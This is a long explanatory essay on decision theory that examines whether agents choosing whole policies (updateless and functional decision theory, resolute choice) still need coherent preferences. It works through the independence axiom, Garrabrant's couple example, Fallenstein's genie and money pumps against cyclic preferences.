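The theory nearest to resolute choice in this scheme is therefore causal decision theory made updateless, and FDT goes beyond it. UDT is harder to place. LessWrong likens UDT's treatment of consequences to evidential decision theory, on which one should choose the act that would be the best news. MacDermott and colleagues think that Dai intended much the same dependence as FDT, though they find the two theories hard to compare because neither has a full formal definition. On either reading, UDT includes an account of dependence that resolute choice lacks.

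## The view that choosing whole policies makes coherence unnecessary

UDT1.1 ranks policies by expected utility, so it needs an agent with coherent preferences. Some people who helped develop updateless decision theory consider this requirement an unnecessary holdover. They argue that the standard arguments for coherence assume an agent that decides afresh at every node, and that an agent that chooses a whole policy can reject this assumption. Their objection is mainly to the independence axiom.

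### Hammond's result

The best-known argument for independence from choices over time is the economist Peter Hammond's, which McClennen argued against in his book. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considered agents that have to know what to do in every finite decision tree. He proved that if an agent's behavior meets two conditions in all of them, its preferences satisfy independence. Later writers usually state these conditions as dynamic consistency and separability. (Hammond divides the ground a little differently. His "consistency" means treating what is left of a tree as one would treat the same tree standing alone, and his "consequentialism" means that only the available consequences matter, whatever the shape of the tree.)

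A small decision tree shows why the two conditions have this effect. Suppose an agent violates independence by preferring A to B but preferring "B with probability p, otherwise C" to "A with probability p, otherwise C". In the tree, the agent receives C with probability 1 − p and otherwise reaches a node where it chooses between A and B.

1. At the start, the agent prefers the plan of choosing B, because that plan amounts to the mixture it likes better.
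2. By dynamic consistency, it chooses B if it reaches the node.
3. By separability, it chooses at the node as if A and B were the whole problem, so it chooses A.

It can't do both. McClennen's agent is an example, where A is the certain $2,400, B is the 33-in-34 chance of $2,500, C is nothing, and p is 34%.

Step 1 also assumes that an agent ranks a plan just as it ranks the prospect that the plan amounts to. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Reduction in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*.

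Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, gives the result a more intuitive basis. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems small. Then the man realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it, so buying the radio would be a foreseeable mistake. Hammond proves that an agent can avoid such mistakes in every finite tree only if its preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence. If they are also continuous, the agent ranks prospects by expected utility.

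The man with the car considers the radio separately from the rest of the purchase. That is harmless with radios, but someone who chooses whole policies would deny that it is always legitimate. On their view, an option's value at a node can depend on the policy it belongs to.

Hammond's two conditions together imply independence, but this does not show that an agent needs independence to be safe from exploitation. An agent can keep dynamic consistency and give up separability, in which case it still violates independence and chooses B at the node, as planned. *On The Independence Axiom* (Ihor 2026) is the latest full statement of this argument. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive from his other postulates, until János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky found consistent geometries without it.

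Ihor first wrote that sophisticated choice would protect an agent equally well. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that money pumps can still work on a sophisticated agent that violates independence, and Ihor added a note conceding this, so the defence depends on resolute choice.

In a sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* (2026), Ihor adds a guarantee. Suppose an agent foresees the whole of a finite tree, ranks the complete plans, and carries out the top one. Suppose also that its ranking rule always prefers a plan that does at least as well as another in every state of the world and better in at least one. Then no series of offers in that tree can leave the agent worse off in every state than if it had refused them all, because refusing everything is one of the plans, and the rule would rank it above any plan that did worse in every state. The rule does not have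 to be expected utility, but it must rank some plan at the top, which a cyclic ranking may not do.

### Worlds that an observation rules out

The argument so far shows that an agent can violate independence without being open to this kind of loss. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks the case for independence was mistaken from the start. In a December 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* discusses at length, he wrote that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that "whenever you make an observation, you stop caring about the possible worlds" where it went differently.

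Separability fits this description. When the agent in the small tree reaches its node, it has learned that it is not getting C. Separability then requires it to choose as if C had never been possible. An updateless agent does not follow this rule. Garrabrant concludes that the discovery of updateless choice should have led people to rethink utility theory as a whole, and that they failed to notice this.

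His alternative is to give UDT a total ordering of lotteries, a ranking from best to worst that allows ties and need not satisfy independence. This fits easily into UDT1.1, where M already assigns each policy a lottery over histories. The agent picks the policy whose lottery ranks highest, without computing expected utilities.

Garrabrant claims only that a rational agent doesn't need a utility function, not that it can't have one. UDT as Dai stated it doesn't violate independence, since even an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging is maximizing expected utility over policies. *On The Independence Axiom* treats updating on an observation and satisfying independence as formally the same thing, and one commenter correctly objected that UDT satisfies independence without updating. Choosing updatelessly removes a reason to satisfy independence, but an updateless agent can still satisfy it.

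The sequel is more careful and separates three questions: how an agent should rank prospects, which prospect it should associate with each option, and how its earlier and later choices should fit together. In UDT, the answers to the second and third questions were new, but the answer to the first remained the standard one.

### The placeholder in UDT

Dai says that doubts about that standard answer came before UDT and helped produce it. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, Dai (2009) accepted the usual argument for the axiom when its probabilities are those of possible worlds. The argument is that only one possible world is actual, so what an agent prefers in one shouldn't depend on what happens in the others. Dai thought this argument failed when an agent is uncertain about where or when it is within a world.

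Suppose someone copies you while you sleep, and you both wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. C is the best choice because you will both press the same button, so each vaccine will go to one of you. But from inside the room, C looks like an even gamble between the effects of A and B. The independence axiom implies that such a gamble can't be better than both. Dai argued that "I get vaccine A" has no utility by itself, because its value depends on what the other one gets.

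Nesov replied that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because possible worlds can in effect trade with each other. For example, a coin toss might determine which of two agents will exist. The one that exists could produce either one unit of what it values or three units of what the other would have valued. Before the toss, the expected amount of what each agent values is half a unit if both would serve themselves, and one and a half units if both would serve the other. Nesov suggested comparing whole strategies by expected utility or "some other order to that effect".

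Dai published UDT two months later. In a 2026 comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai wrote that UDT came partly from asking what happens without independence. In the original write-up, Dai still used expected utility to deal with mathematical uncertainty, but wrote, "Consider it a temporary placeholder until that problem is solved." As far as Dai knows, nobody has solved it.

M represents an agent's uncertainty about what would happen if it implemented a policy, so this placeholder is the expected-utility sum, which is central to the theory. Garrabrant's ordering of lotteries is one candidate to replace the sum.

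### A couple that keeps to its policy

Garrabrant's example of an agent that reasonably violates independence is a married couple. Alice and Bob are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob prefers Boston by a wider margin. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, in which case they will move there. Garrabrant gives no utilities, so these numbers are only illustrative:

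| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

The couple ranks a prospect by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. This favors balanced results, since the product is low whenever one of them does badly. If Atlanta and Boston were the only options, they would choose Boston. But they have to decide what to do if the offer doesn't come, and so they compare two policies:

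| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 | 0.516 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 0.480 |

Now Atlanta is the better fallback. Bob will probably get his favorite city, so it seems fair for Alice to get hers if he doesn't. Mixing the same 80% chance of California into both options reverses the couple's preference, which violates independence.

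Suppose they adopt the first policy and the offer doesn't come. Someone then lets them switch to Boston for a penny. A couple that updates compares Boston, at 0.40, with Atlanta, at 0.30, and pays the penny, though it could have had Boston for free by adopting the second policy at the start. An updateless couple compares the two policies as they looked at the start, when the first was better, 0.516 to 0.480, so it keeps its penny and moves to Atlanta.

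A sophisticated couple foresees that it would accept the penny offer, so it adopts the second policy. It avoids paying for the switch but settles for 0.480 instead of getting its preferred policy. It would pay a penny beforehand to rule out the later switch, although an updateless couple gets the same result by refusing to switch.

Garrabrant adds that the couple need not have discussed this in advance. They may have been certain of California until the job's funding disappeared overnight. They can still follow the policy they would have chosen if they had thought about it, but they have to work out how likely the offer had been, because that policy depends on it. With the utilities above, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of California was more than 2 in 7, or about 29%. Two couples with the same tastes and the same two remaining cities could therefore move to different places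 because California had been more likely for one couple than for the other.

### Does the couple really violate independence?

One reader of Garrabrant's example objected that multiplying utilities settles disputes between people but doesn't give the couple preferences. The economist John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s that a group whose choices satisfy expected utility theory and respect its members' preferences has to add up their utilities, possibly with weights. An unweighted sum gives Atlanta and Boston 1.3 each, so the couple would be indifferent between them whatever the chance of California. Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. He thinks a single person can reasonably balance different kinds of preference in the same way.

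A second reader accepted the couple's choice but described it with a utility function that depends on whether the job offer came. For instance, California after an offer could be worth 1, Atlanta after no offer 0.6, and Boston after no offer 0.5. The policy with Atlanta as the fallback then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and the policy with Boston has 0.90. Like the original couple, this one chooses Atlanta and refuses to switch, but it satisfies independence. The reader found this description cleaner because the couple cares about what happens in the world and its tastes don't shift with its beliefs.

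The new function gives the right answer at 80%, but it doesn't match the original couple's preferences at other probabilities. If the chance of California had been only 20%, the couple would have wanted Boston as its fallback, but the new function gives Atlanta at any probability. To match the couple's preferences at every probability, the outcomes would have to include how likely the offer had once seemed.

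If an outcome can include disappointment, context and the history of the decision, then no pattern of choices violates independence, and the axiom no longer rules anything out. Ihor makes this objection to all such redescriptions of outcomes. It is fair when someone invents a redescription to rescue the axiom, but weaker when the agent really does care about the added feature.

Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a case of that kind. A planner can give an indivisible good to one person, R, or toss a coin to decide between two others, B and G, with a small loss to whoever gets the good. The planner chooses the coin because it spreads the chances more equally. But once the coin has landed, it can no longer equalize the chances, and giving the good to R would avoid the loss. It seems that a planner who looks only ahead will abandon the plan.

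Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this planner has good reason to carry out the plan. If having a chance is a benefit in itself, B and G have both received that benefit, and giving the good to R after all would take it away from them. The same reasoning explains why the planner shouldn't toss again after the coin lands in B's favor. A second toss at that point would give G a three-in-four chance overall and B only one in four.

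They allow two descriptions of such a planner. If outcomes include only who gets what, the planner violates separability. If outcomes also include the chances people had, it satisfies separability, at least formally. They don't choose between these descriptions, because the planner carries out its plan under either one. The description therefore makes little difference to protection against exploitation, but it does affect whether coherence is unnecessary, because under the second description the planner has coherent preferences about a richer set of outcomes.

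Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend resolute choice for every violation of separability. They also consider agents that dislike unknown odds, like the one in Jaffray's urn example. They think such an agent should take into account anything it learns that changes how uncertain the odds are, and they see no lasting benefit in holding to the earlier plan. For these agents, they would give up Reduction instead. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that choosing whole policies justifies ignoring separability in general. The couple and the planner have a reason to honor their plans because fairness gives weight to what might have been, but not every agent has such a reason.

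### Growth rates and the Allais paradox

*On The Independence Axiom* relies more heavily on a different example, from the ergodicity economics of Ole Peters and his collaborators. This approach evaluates a gamble by how fast one person's wealth would grow over a long run of such gambles. Suppose a fair coin adds 50% to your wealth or takes away 40%. Wealth rises by an average of 5% per round, but one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had. If you keep betting everything, your wealth will almost certainly shrink toward zero. The growth rule amounts to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply, as they do here, and expected wealth when they add up.

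Ihor infers that the agent's utility function depends on the process around it, so changing a component that two gambles share can reverse the agent's preference between them. That would violate the independence axiom. Ihor also holds that such an agent is resolute, because it evaluates its whole path in advance and then follows it.

Several commenters were unconvinced. One argued that the agent has a fixed aim and pursues it differently in different settings. Someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth would behave the same way and still satisfy independence. Ihor answered that the two differ when gains add up, because only the growth rule is then neutral toward risk. The commenter replied that the logarithm is very nearly neutral toward bets that are small relative to wealth, and that neutrality toward large bets risks ruin, which is strange for an agent devoted to growth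 to accept.

Another commenter pointed out that following a plan isn't enough to make Ihor's case, since every dynamically consistent agent does that, including one that maximizes expected utility. Ihor would need an example, which the essay doesn't give, where the agent would prefer to abandon its plan if it chose afresh at some node, but follows the plan anyway.

The sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, withdraws most of this argument. It grants that in any fixed environment the growth rule ranks gambles as some expected-utility rule would, and that nothing in the rule makes an agent resolute. It maintains only that no single utility function reproduces the rule across different kinds of environment. It does say that Garrabrant's couple can violate independence, which makes the couple a better example than the growth rule.

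The essay's defence of ordinary human violations is also uneven. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer one million euros for certain to an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The only difference between the two pairs is that an 89% chance of one million, common to both options in the first, is replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Ihor argues that a large common component is a safety net that lets people take more risk with the rest. As a commenter noticed, people do the reverse here, choosing the safer option when the common component is a million and the riskier one when it is nothing. Ihor's other explanation, that the sure million is a floor people don't want to give up, is at least consistent with this pattern.

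### A single decision

Nesov later argued that choosing a whole policy makes coherence in general unnecessary, not only independence. Decisions can be coherent or incoherent with each other only if there is more than one. Someone who chooses A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday has made three choices that we can compare. An agent that selects one policy for its whole existence has made one choice from one set of options. Everything it does afterwards is part of that choice, so there is no other decision for the choice to cohere with.

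We could try to supply the missing decisions by imagining them. In Nesov's description, most of the agent's policies become unavailable after it has settled its preferences but before it chooses, and we ask which of the remaining policies it would pick. By removing different policies each time, we get a set of choices that we can test for coherence. But the agent never faces these choices, and Nesov doubts that an updateless agent's choices have to be coherent in purely hypothetical cases.

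On this argument, the couple can't be exploited. Their preference for Boston over Atlanta belongs to a situation in which California was never possible, and they are not in that situation. They make only one choice, between two policies, so an exploiter has no other choice to set against it. But a couple with the coherent utility function that depends on the job offer would have made the same choice. An agent that only ever makes one decision may not need coherent preferences, but its behavior may also give us no way to tell that its preferences are incoherent.

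Nesov thinks expected utility theory has a glaring flaw, because it has agents update without justification, but he doesn't regard the argument as a refutation of the theory. He thinks updatelessness also has a glaring flaw, because it has no concept of coherence at all. An updateless agent's individual actions can clearly conflict with what it is supposed to want, and make sense only as parts of its policy. He suspects that any decision theory needs some principle of coherence between actions, though that principle may not be expected utility.

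## The view that the ranking of policies must itself be coherent

Nesov describes an updateless agent as making only one decision, but the agent still has to compare policies to make it. Some people conclude that UDT and FDT change what an agent ranks, from single acts to whole policies, but that the ranking must meet the same standards of coherence as before.

### Expected utility over policies

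The published theories fit this reading. UDT1.1, as McAllister defines it, takes the utilities of histories as given and has no step that produces or corrects them.

FDT needs utilities too, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce for them. If an agent's preferences and judgments of likelihood satisfy Joyce's axioms, it will want to maximize EU(a), as Yudkowsky and Soares define it, under some interpretation of the arrow in their formula. Joyce concluded that decision theories disagree only about the standpoint from which to evaluate an act, not about what is valuable. An agent with cyclic preferences violates the axioms, so adopting FDT's standpoint does not help it.

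More recent work makes the same assumption. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) restates FDT as a search through all possible policy programs for the one that ends with the most utility. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when agents keep their properties over time. They study several versions of UDT, and their results apply to agents that maximize expected utility.

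A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* wrote that an agent acting on a good policy may seem to violate independence at a particular node, but "it still obeys independence when choosing a policy". On this view, the agent has a numerical utility function, though not over the same things as an agent that evaluates each act separately. Ihor granted that this could be right, and that the violations at single nodes might only be a by-product of looking at a policy one piece at a time, but was criticizing how economists and financial advisers apply the axiom to individual gambles. Ihor added that there may always be some higher level at which independence holds, but whether that level is of any practical use is an open question.

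### Fallenstein's genie

In 2012 Benja Fallenstein argued that even an agent that chooses only once needs coherent preferences. *On The Independence Axiom* calls this the most rigorous defence of expected utility on LessWrong. The argument is about what it takes to steer the world in a consistent direction. It does not rely on money pumps, which Fallenstein had not found fully convincing because an agent might violate an axiom only in situations where nobody could exploit it.

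Fallenstein imagines a genie, an AI that can survey every possible lookup table. Each table lists what to do in every situation that could arise, so it is a policy in UDT's sense. The genie's owner has to write a formula that selects one table, and the genie chooses once.

The formula must first be able to rank any set of options from best to worst, with ties allowed. An agent that prefers A to B when only those two are available therefore can't prefer B to A when C is also available. The outcomes the formula ranks include everything that matters to the owner and nothing else. Two tables that give the same probabilities to the same outcomes are equally good.

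Fallenstein then argues for independence with an example. Omega invites you to bet on a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $10,000, a correct bet on tails pays $100, and a wrong bet pays $1. There is a 3% chance that Omega has to leave and cancels the game, making your bet irrelevant. Heads is the better bet if Omega stays, and both bets are equally good if it leaves, so you should bet on heads without waiting to find out whether it will stay.

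An agent that meets these conditions and also satisfies continuity maximizes expected utility. Fallenstein does not insist on continuity. Without continuity, the agent still has a utility function for whatever matters most to it, and needs a further criterion only when two options tie on that function.

*On The Independence Axiom* accepts the argument within its setting but rejects the setting, because the genie surveys all histories from outside time, while real agents make one decision after another and live with the accumulating results. This reply is in tension with the essay's own defence of resolute and updateless choice. As another commenter noticed, an agent that selects a whole policy before observing anything also chooses from outside time. If the genie is a poor model of rational choice, then so is UDT1.1.

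Fallenstein's argument has a different weakness. The genie must select a table, so it needs some way to rank tables. But Fallenstein derives independence by evaluating the bet separately for the case where Omega stays and the case where it leaves, and Garrabrant rejects this kind of reasoning. His couple could reason that the fallback city makes no difference if the job offer comes, and that Boston is better if it doesn't, so Boston must be the better fallback. They choose Atlanta anyway, because they care about how each of them fares under the whole policy.

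Fallenstein would say that the couple's preferences include something they shouldn't. A parent with one old car to give away and two children might rather toss a coin than simply pick a child. Fallenstein argues that a 50% chance is not a feature of the world that anyone can steer toward. If it were all the parent cared about, asking the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them behaved better would do just as well, provided the parent thought either answer equally likely. A parent who prefers the coin must care about something else, such as having used a fair procedure, and should include that in the outcome. This demand is reasonable for the parent but less clearly so for the couple, because they care about how well each of them can expect to do under the policy, and they can't know that without the probabilities.

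### How much coherence one choice needs

Suppose an agent follows the simplest rule and picks a policy that no other available policy beats. If its preferences contain no cycles, every finite set of policies contains such a policy. The agent can find it by starting with any policy and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current one. Without cycles, it never returns to a policy it has left, so it must eventually stop, and nothing beats the policy it stops at.

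If the agent's preferences contain a cycle, the rule fails in a decision tree whose policies lead to all the members of the cycle and to nothing else. The cycle does no harm if the tree also offers something the agent prefers to all of those members. But an agent that can't choose which trees it faces can rely on the rule only if its preferences contain no cycles.

This standard is much weaker than full coherence, since it doesn't require independence, completeness or continuity. Garrabrant's couple meets it easily because they give each policy a number, and a ranking by number can't contain a cycle. Requiring a policy chooser to have fully coherent preferences is therefore too strict. But the argument is sound for cyclic preferences, which the money pumps were designed to exploit.

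### The Upfront Money Pump as a single choice

In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent starts with A and is offered A⁻, B and C in succession. Its policies lead to the same four outcomes as the plans in the standard pump. For each outcome, the agent again prefers one of the others, so no policy is best. Searching longer would not help, since the agent has already compared every pair.

This problem is older than the money pump. Gustafsson suggests that Davidson and his co-authors may have meant their story of the dean to show only that someone with cyclic preferences would regret any choice from the three contracts. In 1964 the economist Gordon Tullock used that regret to argue against cyclic preferences. An agent that chooses a whole policy turns a series of offers into a single choice from a set, which is the kind of choice Tullock's argument is about.

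*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* proposes that an agent with cyclic preferences should look at the full tree before it chooses. One defender of this idea expected the agent to settle on a plan that stops short of a full trip around the cycle, but admitted it was unclear how, and suggested that the agent might just stop searching after a while.

A common way for a program to find the best item in a list is to go through it once, each time keeping the better of the next item and the item kept so far. Suppose the agent examines its possible outcomes this way, in the order A, C, B, A⁻. It replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A⁻, so it adopts the policy of paying for A⁻ and carries it out. These are the trades of the standard money pump, except that the agent makes them while deliberating, without an exploiter. Only two of the 24 possible orders lead it to choose A⁻, but nothing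 in UDT1.1 rules those two out.

Picking one of the eight policies at random, with equal probability, would be worse, because four of them accept A⁻ at node 1 and the agent would therefore pay half the time.

### Rules that reject the losing policy

The uncovered-choice rule does better. As in the standard pump, it rejects only A⁻, because A covers A⁻. This means that A beats both A⁻ and everything A⁻ beats.

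The rule also works in any other finite tree that the agent can see in full. If Y covers X, then Y beats X and everything X beats, so it beats at least one more option than X does. An option that beats the most others is therefore never covered, so the rule always leaves the agent something to choose. Suppose one policy ends with X⁻, while refusing every offer would keep X. Anyone who prefers X to X⁻ should also prefer X to whatever they think worse than X⁻. So X covers X⁻, and the rule rejects the policy that ends with X⁻. An agent that selects its policy by this rule and keeps to it will therefore not pay for what it could have kept for free.

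Some plausible rules don't give this protection. Thomas Schwartz, whose 1990 work Gustafsson cites for the uncovered-choice rule, proposed one in 1970. It permits every option in the smallest group such that no option outside the group beats any option inside it. If the group contains A, it must also contain C, which beats A. It must then contain B, which beats C, and A⁻, which beats B. Starting from any other outcome gives the same result, so the group contains all four. A resolute agent using this rule could therefore select the policy of buying A⁻ and lose money while keeping to its plan.

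The uncovered-choice rule also has drawbacks. It permits A, B and C, so the agent needs another way to choose among them. A fixed convention would be enough, and copies that run the same code would all follow it. But the agent may then end up with B even though it prefers A and could have had A without giving anything up.

The agent's choice will also depend on what else is on offer, whichever option it picks. If it picks B from A, B and C, it does so even though it would pick A from A and B alone. The same problem arises if it picks A or C, since each member of the cycle loses to another in a direct choice. Any rule that selects one member of the cycle therefore violates Fallenstein's condition that adding an option must not reverse a preference between two others.

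Fallenstein imposed that condition because the direction in which an agent steers the world should not depend on which agent is steering. Imagine two assistants with the coffee drinker's preferences who are preparing the same cup. One can add one, two or three lumps of sugar and chooses two. The other can add only one or two and insists on one. They work against each other even though they have the same preferences. Someone who can't pay such an agent to take B might also get it to take B by making C available.

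### Choosing by lottery

An agent can avoid favoring one member of the cycle by drawing lots. In the 1980s, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory of preference that allows cycles but under which every finite set still has an unbeaten option, provided the agent may choose lotteries over the set's members.

Let s(X, Y) be the strength of the agent's preference for X over Y. It is negative if the agent prefers Y, so that s(Y, X) = −s(X, Y), and this change of sign is what "skew-symmetric" refers to in the name of Fishburn's theory. The agent compares a lottery p with a lottery q by calculating

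Σ p(X)·q(Y)·s(X, Y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of outcomes. It prefers p if the sum is positive and q if the sum is negative.

Suppose that all three preferences in the cycle are equally strong, so that s(A, B) = s(B, C) = s(C, A) = 1. A lottery that gives A, B and C a chance of one third each then compares with the three outcomes as follows:

- Against A: ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = 0
- Against B: ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0
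- Against C: ⅓ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × 0 = 0

The lottery ties with each of them, and therefore with every mixture of them. If a small payment makes an outcome worse by ε in every comparison, the lottery's result against A⁻ is ⅓ × ε + ⅓ × (−1 + ε) + ⅓ × (1 + ε) = ε, so the lottery beats A⁻. Nothing beats the lottery, for the same reason that a player of rock, paper, scissors who chooses each move with equal probability can't lose on average.

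If the preferences differ in strength, each outcome's weight is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. For instance, if the agent prefers C to A three times as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C, the weights are three fifths for B and one fifth each for A and C.

UDT1.1 could use such a lottery if it treated a random number as an extra input, so that a policy could prescribe different responses to different draws. But the agent would need to know how strong its preferences are, and the ranking "A over B, B over C, C over A" does not include that information.

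It would also have to give up independence. With equal strengths, the agent prefers A to B. But when it compares an even chance of A or C with an even chance of B or C, the sum is ¼ × (1 − 1 − 1 + 0) = −¼, so it prefers the lottery that includes B. Replacing half of each option with C has reversed its preference.

### A pump aimed at lotteries

Gustafsson describes a money pump that shows what else an agent must accept if it chooses by lottery. He designed it for a method called self-regulation, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended. When it can, a self-regulating agent avoids any option that might lead to an outcome it would not have chosen from all the available plans. If it also follows the uncovered-choice rule, it refuses A⁻ at node 1 of the Upfront Money Pump without selecting a policy for the later nodes.

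Gustafsson thinks the backward-induction argument for accepting A⁻ still applies to such an agent. Ahmed replies that the agent avoids exploitation even if it is irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are rational. But the reply counts in Ahmed's favor if the question is whether an agent with such preferences can protect itself.

The new pump starts with a ticket that gives the agent an equal chance of A, B or C. The exploiter first offers to replace it with the same ticket less one small payment. If the agent refuses, a random event determines its prize, and the exploiter then offers a swap, which costs two small payments:

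- If the agent has drawn A, it can swap it for C.
- If it has drawn B, it can swap it for A.
- If it has drawn C, it can swap it for B.

Each payment is small enough that the agent still prefers the new prize. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would swap whatever it drew. Refusing the first offer would therefore give it an equal chance of A, B or C, minus two payments, so it accepts and loses only one. Self-regulation does not help, because the agent would have chosen neither of the results it can foresee if it were choosing from all the plans.

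An agent that chooses a whole policy can keep the original ticket and refuse every swap. If the preferences are equally strong, this is the best policy under Fishburn's comparison. The ticket ties with every mixture of A, B and C that involves no payment and beats every mixture that involves one, and every other policy includes at least one payment.

But the agent then refuses a swap even though it knows in advance that, whichever prize it draws, it will prefer the one on offer. Gustafsson points out that cyclic preferences make two plausible principles conflict here. The first is that an agent should prefer a lottery to the same lottery with payments deducted. The second is that it should prefer one gamble to another if the first gamble gives it a result it likes better in every event. Fishburn's comparison satisfies the first principle but violates the second. Gustafsson concludes that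 the preferences themselves are irrational.

### Every way out overrides a preference

To avoid A⁻ in the Upfront Money Pump, the agent must also choose against one of its pairwise preferences at some node. A policy overrides a preference at a node if the agent would prefer the outcome of making the other choice there and following the rest of the policy. The table lists every override for each of the eight policies, including overrides at nodes the policy would never reach.

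| Response at nodes 1, 2 and 3 | Ends with | Preferences overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept, accept | A⁻ | None |
| Accept, accept, refuse | A⁻ | A over B at node 2, C over A at node 3 |
| Accept, refuse, accept | A⁻ | C over A⁻ at node 1, B over C at node 2 |
| Accept, refuse, refuse | A⁻ | A over A⁻ at node 1, C over A at node 3 |
| Refuse, accept, accept | B | A⁻ over B at node 1 |
| Refuse, accept, refuse | B | A⁻ over B at node 1, A over B at node 2, C over A at node 3 |
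| Refuse, refuse, accept | C | B over C at node 2 |
| Refuse, refuse, refuse | A | C over A at node 3 |

Accepting every time is the only policy that overrides no preference at any node. This is because a policy with no overrides is the one that backward induction prescribes, and in this tree that policy is to accept every time.

The three outcomes without a payment require the agent to override its preferences at different points. To end with A, it overrides them only at the last node. To end with C, it has to turn down B at node 2. To end with B, it has to turn down A⁻ at the start, while it still has A and could keep it.

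Randomizing makes the override less likely but doesn't remove it. The agent with preferences of equal strength can draw lots as it goes instead of drawing a whole policy at the start. It refuses A⁻, accepts B with probability one third, and accepts C with probability one half if it reaches node 3. A, B and C then each have a one-third chance.

At node 1 the agent prefers that lottery to A⁻, so refusing A⁻ overrides no preference. At node 2 it compares B with an even chance of A or C, and the two tie. It acts against a preference only at node 3, when the draw requires it to keep A but it prefers C, which happens one time in three. To avoid that override, it would have to accept C every time, and backward induction would then lead it to choose A⁻ again.

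### What the added rule contributes

We can separate the effect of the rule from the effect of keeping to a policy by comparing agents that use the same rule but differ in whether they keep to a policy. With the uncovered-choice rule, even the naive agent refuses A⁻ in the Upfront Money Pump, so the rule alone is enough in that tree. In the standard pump, the naive agent may still pay, but an agent that keeps to its policy does not. With Schwartz's 1970 rule, either agent may pay in either pump.

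A UDT agent keeps to the policy it selects, unlike the naive agent in the standard pump. But UDT has no rule for selecting a policy when the preferences form a cycle. One participant in the early discussions of UDT called it "rather vacuous", partly because it specified little about the structure of preference or how to choose the strategy. Dai's expected-utility sum resolves that complaint for agents with coherent preferences. Choosing a whole policy lets an agent with cyclic preferences block these pumps only if its selection rule excludes A⁻, and its designer would have to get that rule from outside UDT.

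## The objection that a resolute agent acts against its preferences or changes them

Suppose a designer supplies a rule that excludes A⁻ and builds an agent that sticks to whatever policy the rule selects. For the Upfront Money Pump, a table with three entries would be enough: refuse A⁻, refuse B, refuse C. Gustafsson accepts that this agent would keep its money, but he doubts that it would be rational, because he thinks it must either act against its own preferences or give them up.

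Whether resoluteness is rational is a separate question from whether someone could build a machine that behaves resolutely. In *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, Etchart-Vincent (2002) judges ways of choosing over time by whether they are rational, whether people are psychologically capable of them, and whether the calculations are manageable. Gustafsson's objection concerns only rationality. He uses money pumps to show that certain preferences are irrational, so he does not see it as a problem that real people don't let anyone pump them repeatedly.

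### Six accounts of resoluteness

Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature that explain how a plan could get an agent to stick to it. To compare them, suppose the agent has planned to refuse all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump. It has refused A⁻ and B and is now at node 3, where it holds A and is offered C.

On the counter-preferential approach, the agent still prefers C to A but refuses C anyway. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to choose against the preference one has at the moment of choice, at least when there are finitely many options. The description of a final outcome should include everything the agent cares about. If the agent cares about its plan, its preference between A and C already reflects that. So if it still prefers C, it has no remaining reason to refuse C.

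On the revision approach, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences. It now prefers A to A⁻, B and C, so it refuses C without any conflict. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has to drop its preferences to escape exploitation, there was probably something wrong with them. He also argues that this agent is no longer in the original decision tree. At node 1, it could refuse A⁻ and either keep its preferences or change them, and a complete tree has to show both options. Changing them might also cost the agent money. Suppose A⁻ costs it $1 and changing its preferences would cost it $2. Before the change, it would rather lose the $1, so it buys A⁻.

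The constraint approach holds that adopting a plan takes away the ability to depart from it, so the agent can't accept C. Gustafsson finds this implausible because people who have made a plan still feel able to abandon it, even if they end up carrying it out. Here too, he thinks the account adds an option to the tree, and that option may cost more than the exploiter charges. Sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast, for example, is a different option for Odysseus from sailing past them untied. Etchart-Vincent also notes that outside help, such as throwing away one's bottles to avoid drinking, changes the decision problem.

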